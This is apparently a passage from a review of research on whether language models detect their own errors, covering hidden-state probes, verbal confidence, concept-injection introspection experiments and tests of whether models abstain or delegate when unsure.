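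Testing only on disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage of the model's own probe. On those questions, the other model is right exactly when the first is wrong, so any private information in the other model's states lowers the accuracy of the probe that uses them, while private information in the first model's states raises the accuracy of its own probe. The result is still evidence that private information exists, but it is a poor measure of how much there is.

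The mathematical result is limited in a different way, because the probes read the models' states before the models had begun a solution and could have made a mistake in it. A model might have no private information about whether it will solve a problem and still register a mistake once it has made one.

### Errors in written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on 100 mathematics problems to detect errors from a model's hidden state at the end of its written solution. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95. The model's stated confidence scored 0.67, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

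Qwen2.5-3B gave the best result on new problems. Probes on the other four models tested this way scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Yuan and colleagues report 0.977 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the largest model in any of these probing studies, but they used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on part of a set and tests it on the rest. Such figures can mislead when there are only 100 problems, and the smallest model's probe fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems. The 72B model also solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model, which suggests that something went wrong in generating or grading its solutions. A probe could then score highly by detecting unfinished answers, for example.

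Part of the signal seems to reflect the particular attempt, not just the problem. Yuan and colleagues had models attempt each problem five times and compared the right and wrong attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 on wrong attempts and 0.28 on right ones, across the 18 problems that had both. The probe for a DeepSeek reasoning model showed no reliable difference, so although it scored 0.85 overall, it may mostly have been detecting hard problems.

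Yuan and colleagues also argue that the error is not visible in the text. From the first step of a solution, their probe scored 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies only 0.59. A stronger text classifier might have scored higher. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave a text classifier 11 features of the complete reasoning, such as how often sentences checked or retraced earlier work. The classifier scored 0.78 for the reasoning model Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while a probe scored 0.81 for both. The probe's lead was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance before crediting the hidden states.

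They also examined which failures the probe caught. They had the model start again 8 or 16 times from several points in each wrong solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. This separated problems the model could hardly ever solve, solutions that one step had ruined, and solutions that remained recoverable to the end. The 8B model's probe rated 81% of the ruined solutions and 47% of the recoverable ones as more likely right than wrong. The probe was still well calibrated overall because most of the test solutions were right.

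A probe trained differently on the same hidden states reversed this order, giving the ruined solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones. The information a probe reveals therefore depends on what researchers train it to find. Finding the step that ruined a solution was harder still, and no single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the solution's length.

### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information

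A model's hidden states may differ between right and wrong answers without any later layer responding to the difference. A researcher can train a probe, a classifier that takes hidden states as input, to detect this difference, but training the probe does not require the model to perform the same calculation.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found an error signal that seemed to have little connection with the final answer. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some of them, replaced an intermediate answer with a wrong one. Probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems almost perfectly, with scores above 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error they hadn't been trained on. But among the altered problems, the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the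 final answer wrong.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models have information they don't use. The probes had learned to detect planted errors, and every problem in the second test contained one, so there was little reason to expect their scores to differ between failures and non-failures. Goel and colleagues also counted a failure only when a model solved the unaltered problem and missed the altered one. The models solved 23–31% of the unaltered problems, so most of their wrong answers counted as non-failures. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present, and say that testing whether the model relies on it would require changing the internal states directly.

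Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Removing it during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. They also blended hidden states from a right solution into a wrong one, and in the 3B model an equal blend reduced accuracy to zero. When they used the probe to choose among 12 solutions, the 3B model got 62% of problems right, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

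The experiments by Yuan and colleagues support the narrower conclusion that these methods do not turn wrong solutions into right ones. The blended states made the output incoherent, which is little evidence of what the original signal did. A model that cannot correct an error could still use a sign of it, for instance by declining to answer, but the experiments did not test this.

### Confidence and changes of mind

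Two studies led by Kumaran at Google DeepMind looked for information that models use. In the first, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They rescaled the probability of the chosen answer to match accuracy and used the result as the model's confidence. The model then received advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and answered again. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no answer. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer.

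When its first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with that answer, Gemma shifted sharply from nearly always switching to nearly always repeating its first choice as its confidence rose. The halfway point of this shift was at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%.

An ideal reasoner would also have a threshold, but a lower one. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, then:

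new confidence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This falls below one half only when p is less than a, so the ideal thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing and should have no influence, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its confidence was above 0.77. Averaged over all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have.

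Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. It abandoned 39% of its answers under opposing advice when it could see them, compared with 85% when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Whether a model keeps an answer thus depends on the prompt as well as the strength of its first choice.

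The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC2 of 0.88, so the threshold is evidence that information related to correctness affects behaviour. But the threshold could arise without a separate process that monitors the answer. With the first answer hidden, the model was in effect answering the question again with advice added. If it had favoured one option only slightly the first time, weak advice would be enough to change its answer.

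### Changing confidence from the inside

The second study manipulated confidence as well as measuring it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the models' confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

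GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But abstaining improved accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% when GPT-4o had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Assuming its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a withdrawal gap of only 10 points.

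To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states they could change. They selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the direction for "more confident", then added or subtracted a small amount of it while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. Subtracting the direction raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

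Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The experiment shows that something in this direction controls abstention, but it is less certain that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a preference for or against abstaining. Their measure of the shift in confidence included the same gap, which almost determines whether the model abstains, since the model picks its most probable option. A direction taken from questions without an option to abstain would give a cleaner test.

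In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence affected its choices about as strongly as the instruction did. It also abstained much more readily than instructed. With a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma largely failed to follow the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The researchers used the most effective rewording. In all four models they tested, stated confidence predicted abstention even after they accounted for the probability of the answer.

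A signal that guides abstention can be a poor sign of error. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe just before the answer scored only 0.59 at separating right from wrong answers, and the model's confidence scored 0.62. The hidden states held no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention. The steering results fit these low scores. Steering Gemma from low to high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, but lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The questions it had declined at low confidence were therefore not much harder for it than the ones it had answered.

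## What a model's stated confidence is based on

When a model says it is 90% sure of an answer, the figure could come from at least four sources, and each source predicts something different:

- An internal sign of error, of the kind that probes look for. Confidence should then drop on wrong answers even when the question looks easy, and a model should predict its own errors better than another model can.
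- How hard the question looks. Long, technical or obscure questions should then get low confidence whether or not the model can answer them. Models should agree on which questions are doubtful, and one model's confidence should predict another's errors about as well as its own.
- Working the problem out again. Confidence should then be most informative when the model has room to reason, and mainly on problems with steps to repeat. It should help less with facts, which a model either recalls or does not.
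- Habits of phrasing. If a model has picked up a confident tone in training, its ratings should depend on how someone asks for them and differ little between right and wrong answers.

Several sources can contribute to the same rating.

### What a model stores after it answers

The best evidence for an internal source comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its earlier answers, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model seems to have formed much of the rating before it reached the request and stored it at the line break straight after the answer.

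To test this, the researchers altered the hidden state at the line break. Adding a direction associated with high or low confidence moved the rating up or down, while the same change one token later had no effect. Swapping in the hidden state from a question with a low rating also lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The researchers then blocked the position that produces the rating from attending to the line break. This changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model was apparently not judging the answer afresh. The line-break blocking result appeared only with a shortened prompt, and most ratings did not change, so other routes probably carry part of the information.

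The confidence ratings reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The ratings do not seem to be based mainly on how the question looks, either. Hidden states from just before the answer predicted only about a quarter as much of the variation as those from just after it, and altering the earlier states did not change the rating.

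Despite this extra information, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC2 of 0.71 versus 0.75). In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than probability-based confidence, and that the two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The gap can be wider in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence as uninformative, although the spread of the model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better.

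Habits of phrasing probably account for part of this gap. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small instruction-tuned models got only 16–29% of a set of ten-option questions right, and all of them overstated their confidence. Rewording the prompt left fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies with a usable confidence rating on three of five datasets. The rewording could have disrupted a habit of reporting a number, but it could not have removed an internal sign of error.

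### One scale of difficulty, different thresholds

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence carries information specific to that model. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, competition mathematics, olympiad mathematics and scientific programming. Each model gave a brief explanation and then a yes or no. The researchers separately recorded whether it answered correctly.

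The analysis treated each yes or no as the result of a hidden judgement of difficulty and a threshold. If two models have the same judgement but different thresholds, they disagree only where the bolder model says yes and the more cautious one says no. On the general knowledge questions, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in these hidden judgements. The thresholds partly carried over between benchmarks, as models that said yes often on one tended to do so on others. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

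The case for a single scale is weaker on the other factual benchmarks. The main scale accounted for 48% of the variation on the academic questions. On the legal questions it accounted for 36%, and a second scale accounted for 31%. Moran and Whiting argue that models that nearly always say yes or nearly always say no make the number of scales look larger than it is.

A shared scale might still leave room for some self-knowledge. To look for it, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question they calculated two differences, counting "yes" and a right answer as 1, and "no" and a wrong answer as 0:

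confidence difference = A's confidence − B's confidence

performance difference = A's result − B's result

Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation between these two differences across all questions. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the more confident model tends to be the one that gets the question right.

Suppose models A and B rank 100 questions identically from easiest to hardest. A rates the first 50 as answerable, and B rates the first 80 as answerable. Each model gets 45 of the first 50 right, 15 of the next 30 and 2 of the last 20. A is then right on 90% of the questions it rates as answerable and 34% of the rest, and B on 75% and 10%, so each model's confidence is informative about which questions it gets right. Their ratings differ only on the middle 30 questions, which only B rates as answerable, and each model gets 15 of those right. B's greater confidence is therefore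 no reason to prefer its answers, and the pairwise calibration is zero. If B had got most of those 30 right and A only a few, the pairwise calibration would have been positive.

Pairwise calibration was close to zero, averaging 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. These averages may still overstate self-knowledge, because a difference in overall accuracy between two models can raise the figure. For example, a model that always says it cannot answer, and then refuses to, would have high pairwise calibration with any competent model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except competition mathematics.

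The figures could also be low because a yes or no is a coarse measure of confidence. To test this, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement attached to its result. This preserved how well each model's confidence predicted its own success, but removed the agreement between models about which questions were hard. Pairwise calibration was then clearly higher than in the real data, again except in competition mathematics, so the yes-or-no format alone does not explain the low figures. The models' confidence did carry some information about their success, but nearly all of it was shared between models.

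The study does not test whether a model notices an error in an answer it has given. Models judged most questions before answering them. In the only other condition, models that had succeeded with extra help judged whether they could have managed without it. Kumaran and colleagues found that most of the information behind Gemma's ratings appeared only after the answer, so confidence before and after answering may have different sources.

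### Surface cues and solving the problem when asked

Models' confidence only partly matched the difficulty of general knowledge questions in a study by Moran and Whiting. They placed each question on two scales, one for the models' confidence and one for their performance. The two correlated at 0.59 over all the questions, but at 0.23 after the researchers removed those on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of this drop occurs because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range, which itself lowers the correlation. Moran and Whiting suggest that on the remaining questions, confidence follows surface cues such as length and vocabulary.

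They did test how much such cues can predict. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, they trained a simple classifier on features of the question's wording, such as its length and reading level. A second version also used features of the model's explanation, such as how often it hedged. They compared these with the model's own judgement, averaged over 20 attempts, and with the average judgement of all the models. The table gives the AUROC2 of each:

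| Questions | Model | Own judgement | All models' judgement | Wording of question | Wording and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
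| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On the first three rows, the wording of the question predicted success at least about as well as the model's own judgement. On general knowledge, the wording predicted almost nothing, so the models cannot have relied on crude features like length there. Classifiers also given the model's explanation beat its own judgement in four of the seven cases, which suggests that a model's text can contain signs of error that its yes-or-no judgement leaves out. For example, longer explanations tended to precede wrong answers. Like probes, the classifiers had the advantage of being trained on marked answers.

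The average judgement of all the models did better than the model's own in every case but one, where the two were about equal. This is what we would expect if the models share a sense of difficulty, though averaging also cancels out their individual mistakes.

Competition mathematics was the only benchmark where greater confidence predicted better performance even between models of similar accuracy. But the effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median pairwise calibration was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs where both models or neither had this training. Moran and Whiting found that when reasoning models were asked whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it in their explanation and reported the outcome. To identify these attempts, Moran and Whiting looked for at least three of five signs, including numbered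 steps, calculation words and more than 120 words of text. This rule is rough, and they had no labelled examples to test it on, but they describe the difference between the reasoning models and the others as far from subtle.

Confidence based on solving the problem can help someone decide whether to trust the answer. But producing it takes about as much computation as answering, and a model that makes the same mistake both times it attempts the problem will be confident in the wrong answer.

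### Whether a model can report on itself better than others can

A model has privileged access when it can use information about its internal state that an outside observer can't get. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour. The same paper describes a model that judged its own sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it had just written, which any reader could do. The model had seemed to have privileged access to the temperature, but when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

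Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access where they could measure the truth directly. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can calculate which of two sentences it favours. Song and colleagues used pairs with a small grammatical difference, as between "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and compared two quantities:

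direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

reported preference = log P(reply that picks sentence 1) − log P(reply that picks sentence 2)

If a model can consult its own probabilities, its reported preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than another model's. But this could also happen if it can't consult them, because no other model is as similar to it as it is to itself. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models that varied in how similar they were to one another, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

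The models judged grammar well, whether measured by the probabilities they assigned to sentences or by their reports when asked. But the preferences shown by the two methods correlated at no more than 0.25, even within the same model. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of nearly identical models. The result was the same when models were asked which word was more likely to come next, even for random sequences with no correct continuation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Their study also concerns knowledge of language, and a model might have access to signs of factual error without having access to its preferences between sentences.

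By contrast, two studies closer to error awareness found no evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. The study also found no private self-knowledge when the answers were hidden. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two small models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

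By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. However, the other models all came from outside that model's family, so similarity between models, which Song and colleagues controlled for, could account for part of the advantage. Ashuach and colleagues found some private information about factual errors, but the advantage was small and they found it with probes, not in what the models said.

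### Planting a concept and asking the model about it

Researchers can test self-report more directly by changing something inside a model and asking about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. The procedure, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the model's hidden state when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
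2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its processing, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the concept to the hidden states at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names it correctly.

Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway, so saying the word is weak evidence. Reporting that something is there before saying the word requires a further step.

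At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply push a model towards answering "yes", and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The models may still have invented some of what they said. For instance, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

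*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made small open models answer yes more often, even to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected.

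Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. On this view, correct names come mostly from the injection, which pushes the model towards the concept as it writes. Two further results support this. Naming became much rarer when the injection stopped before the reply began. Naming also improved more than detection did when the researchers made the model say the planted word earlier in the conversation. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an even wider gap between detection and naming in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also handles images. The model reported an injection for 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%.

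Part of Qwen's detection rate still came from its tendency to agree. At one setting with a high detection rate, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think it really detected some of them.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Internal features they call gates push the model towards answering "no" by default. Many other features respond to unusual activity in particular directions and together suppress the gates, and the model reports an injection when the gates are weak enough. Returning the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends mostly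 on other, later parts of the network, which fits the gap that Lederman and Mahowald found.

Models detected injections reliably only after post-training. Gemma's pretrained version reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also examined successive versions of OLMo. After training on example answers, it still gave many false alarms, but these fell almost to zero after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In further experiments, training on the preferred answers alone did not help, so the contrast within each pair was crucial.

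Post-training can also keep a model from reporting what it detects. When researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The original detection rate was probably low because the model had learned to deny having thoughts. A low rate of self-report is therefore poor evidence that a signal is absent.

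### Planted thoughts and odd prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what these detections mean. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would do as well as one that monitors its own internal activity.

Singh and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials but also reported injected thoughts on many of the added trials. Offering "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option did not fix this. Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "injection", while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the original test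 and failed the new one.

Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so those models might do better. They also accept that telling an injection from an odd prompt would not settle whether a model monitors its own states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own thinking. A model could also monitor its own states without being able to tell what caused them.

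In reply, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to report which. A general tendency to say yes would not help a model identify the position. Three open models averaged 44% to 66% correct, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. False alarms varied greatly with the labels, and in one condition Llama 3.1 8B correctly said "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. The researchers tested only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

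The models rarely reported that position when the concept's name was put into the text instead of injected, so they were not just reacting to a word. But a single word is less odd than an instruction to be obsessed with something. The dispute is also partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues say a model introspects when it detects an unusual internal state and its report depends on that state in the right way, while Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents the state as its own.

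### Why noticing a planted concept is not noticing a wrong answer

A model that could perfectly detect concepts planted in its internal state could still be bad at finding its mistakes, because whether an answer is wrong also depends on the world. The model that named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of an award he had not received was 93% confident. If that figure matched its internal state, the model had introspected correctly despite giving a wrong answer.

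An injection is also an artificial disturbance, and the researchers chose the layers and strengths at which models detected it best. A wrong answer usually comes from ordinary processing, so the model's internal state may look normal. In the probing study by Orgad and colleagues, signs of error were weakest when the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of whether a model notices its mistakes. He made Claude reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he had also injected a representation of that word into the model's activity before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to check a reply partly against its own earlier activity. Such a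 check could catch a word inserted by someone else, but it would miss a confident error, because the model's earlier activity favoured that answer.

A model can find a wrong answer without introspection, by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Its ability to detect planted concepts could still be related to its ability to recognize its own errors, for instance if the features that suppress its default "no" when asked about a planted concept also respond to ordinary uncertainty. Researchers could test this by changing those features in one model and checking whether both its detection of planted concepts and the AUROC2 of its confidence in its own answers change.

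## Whether models act on their own doubts

Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers and is less confident in 16 of them than in any of its right ones. If it still states all 20 as fact, its lower confidence doesn't help people who see only the answers. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or using other tools. An agent may act on a wrong answer before a person can check it.

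Testing what models do also avoids one weakness of asking them to rate their confidence. Models learn from human writing, so they can produce a believable rating by imitating how people talk about similar questions. They have less to imitate when they make a choice that earns or loses points. Kumaran and colleagues found that internal confidence drives models' decisions to abstain, but habit can also influence those decisions, as it can the keep-or-withdraw choices in Cacioli's battery.

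### Answering or passing the question to a teammate

Psychologists test animals' confidence by letting them decline difficult trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea into the Delegate Game, which has three steps:

1. The model answers every question on its own, which gives a baseline record of what it gets right.
2. The prompt shows the model 50 other questions with its own answers, unmarked, and whether a simulated teammate got each question right. It does not show the teammate's answers.
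3. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right.

A model that acts on its doubts should pass on the questions it got wrong at baseline. Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on scientific and factual questions, both multiple-choice and short-answer.

A model could also do well by passing on questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after accounting for other variables. These variables included the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the scientific questions, how hard people had rated it. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people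 would know the answer.

Many models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. If a model got half the questions wrong and passed on half, a plain correlation of 0.3 would mean it passed on 65% of the questions it got wrong and 35% of those it got right. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets.

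The correlation was higher, nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman replaced baseline correctness with the entropy of the model's baseline answer. Entropy reflects the model's uncertainty, whether or not the answer was right. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers only poorly to moderately in these models, with an AUROC2 between 0.5 and 0.75. The low correlation with correctness is therefore partly a failure of monitoring, since even a model that acted perfectly on such poor information would pass on many questions it could answer.

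Newer models generally did better, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. Newer models were also more capable, so the trend cannot show whether recency or capability mattered. The two newest, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without extended reasoning, did poorly. Ackerman suggests that a bias towards answering rather than delegating may explain GPT-5's result. Four OpenAI models were tested on four question sets, and this bias was significant in 15 of the 16 combinations. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, found the opposite bias in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which delegated too much.

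These biases lowered the teams' accuracy. A team could match its better member if the model always answered or always delegated, so useful doubts should raise accuracy above that level. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team exceeded it, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another, and most teams fell well short. Several models also misjudged which questions were difficult, delegating more of the factual questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at those.

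Still, the models' decisions to delegate in the game reflected internal doubt more than their stated confidence did. In most of Ackerman's comparisons, delegation followed entropy more closely than stated confidence did, and surface cues less closely.

However, a model could delegate without separately judging its answer. In the main game, the model used the same next token either to answer or to delegate, so it could delegate just because no answer was probable enough, without any monitoring. When Ackerman had models decide first and answer later, the relation between delegation and entropy became weaker but generally remained. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which questions are hard, so a stricter test would compare each model's choices with other models' doubts as well as its own.

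### Changing an answer without seeing it

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told in the prompt, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong. It is then asked for a different answer without being shown the earlier one. To succeed, it must predict what it would have said and avoid it.

Rewording a prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman also told the models that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. The score compares the two change rates:

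score = (change rate when told the answer was wrong − change rate when told it was lost) ÷ (100% − change rate when told it was lost)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after a message saying they were wrong scores (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5. The best score was about that high. Choosing again at random among four options would change 75% of the answers, and every model changed far fewer than that.

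Models might also change their answers without anticipating them, for example by picking an implausible option or choosing more randomly. Ackerman could check this only for models with available token probabilities. Of these, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that these strategies could not explain on both question sets. According to the interim report, when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o changed an answer, they chose their second favourite from the baseline test between 44% and 73% of the time. Choosing randomly among the other three options would give 33%.

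OpenAI's models were the most convincing at this game despite their bias against delegating. Ackerman takes the different patterns in the two games as a sign that assessing confidence and anticipating an answer are separate skills. This evidence is only suggestive because the models differ in many other ways.

In the game, every model was more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of at baseline. Telling a model that it is wrong therefore has the least effect on its most confident answers, including confident errors, at least when the model isn't shown them.

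### Abstaining when errors are costly

If models act on their doubts, they should abstain more often when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a scoring rule of one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering with a probability p of being right then earns on average:

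expected score = p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with 100 it is 99%.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence did not change much either. Wang and colleagues then calculated what the models would have scored if they had followed their own stated confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and divided by 1 + λ:

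| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3 Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models know their uncertainty but fail to use it. This fits GPT-5 nano, whose average confidence was far below the 91% it needed to justify answering. Qwen, by contrast, was so overconfident that its stated confidence was often high enough to call for answering, and following it would still have lost many points. None of the ten models' stated confidence was good enough to earn points on this test, since each model would have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

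The prompt may have encouraged answering, because it asked for the model's "best answer" straight after the rule. A second version told models to use their confidence and abstain if they were not sure enough, but it kept the request for a best answer and made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explicitly asked 11 frontier models to maximise their expected score, with penalties from 1 to 100, and also found that they hardly ever abstained.

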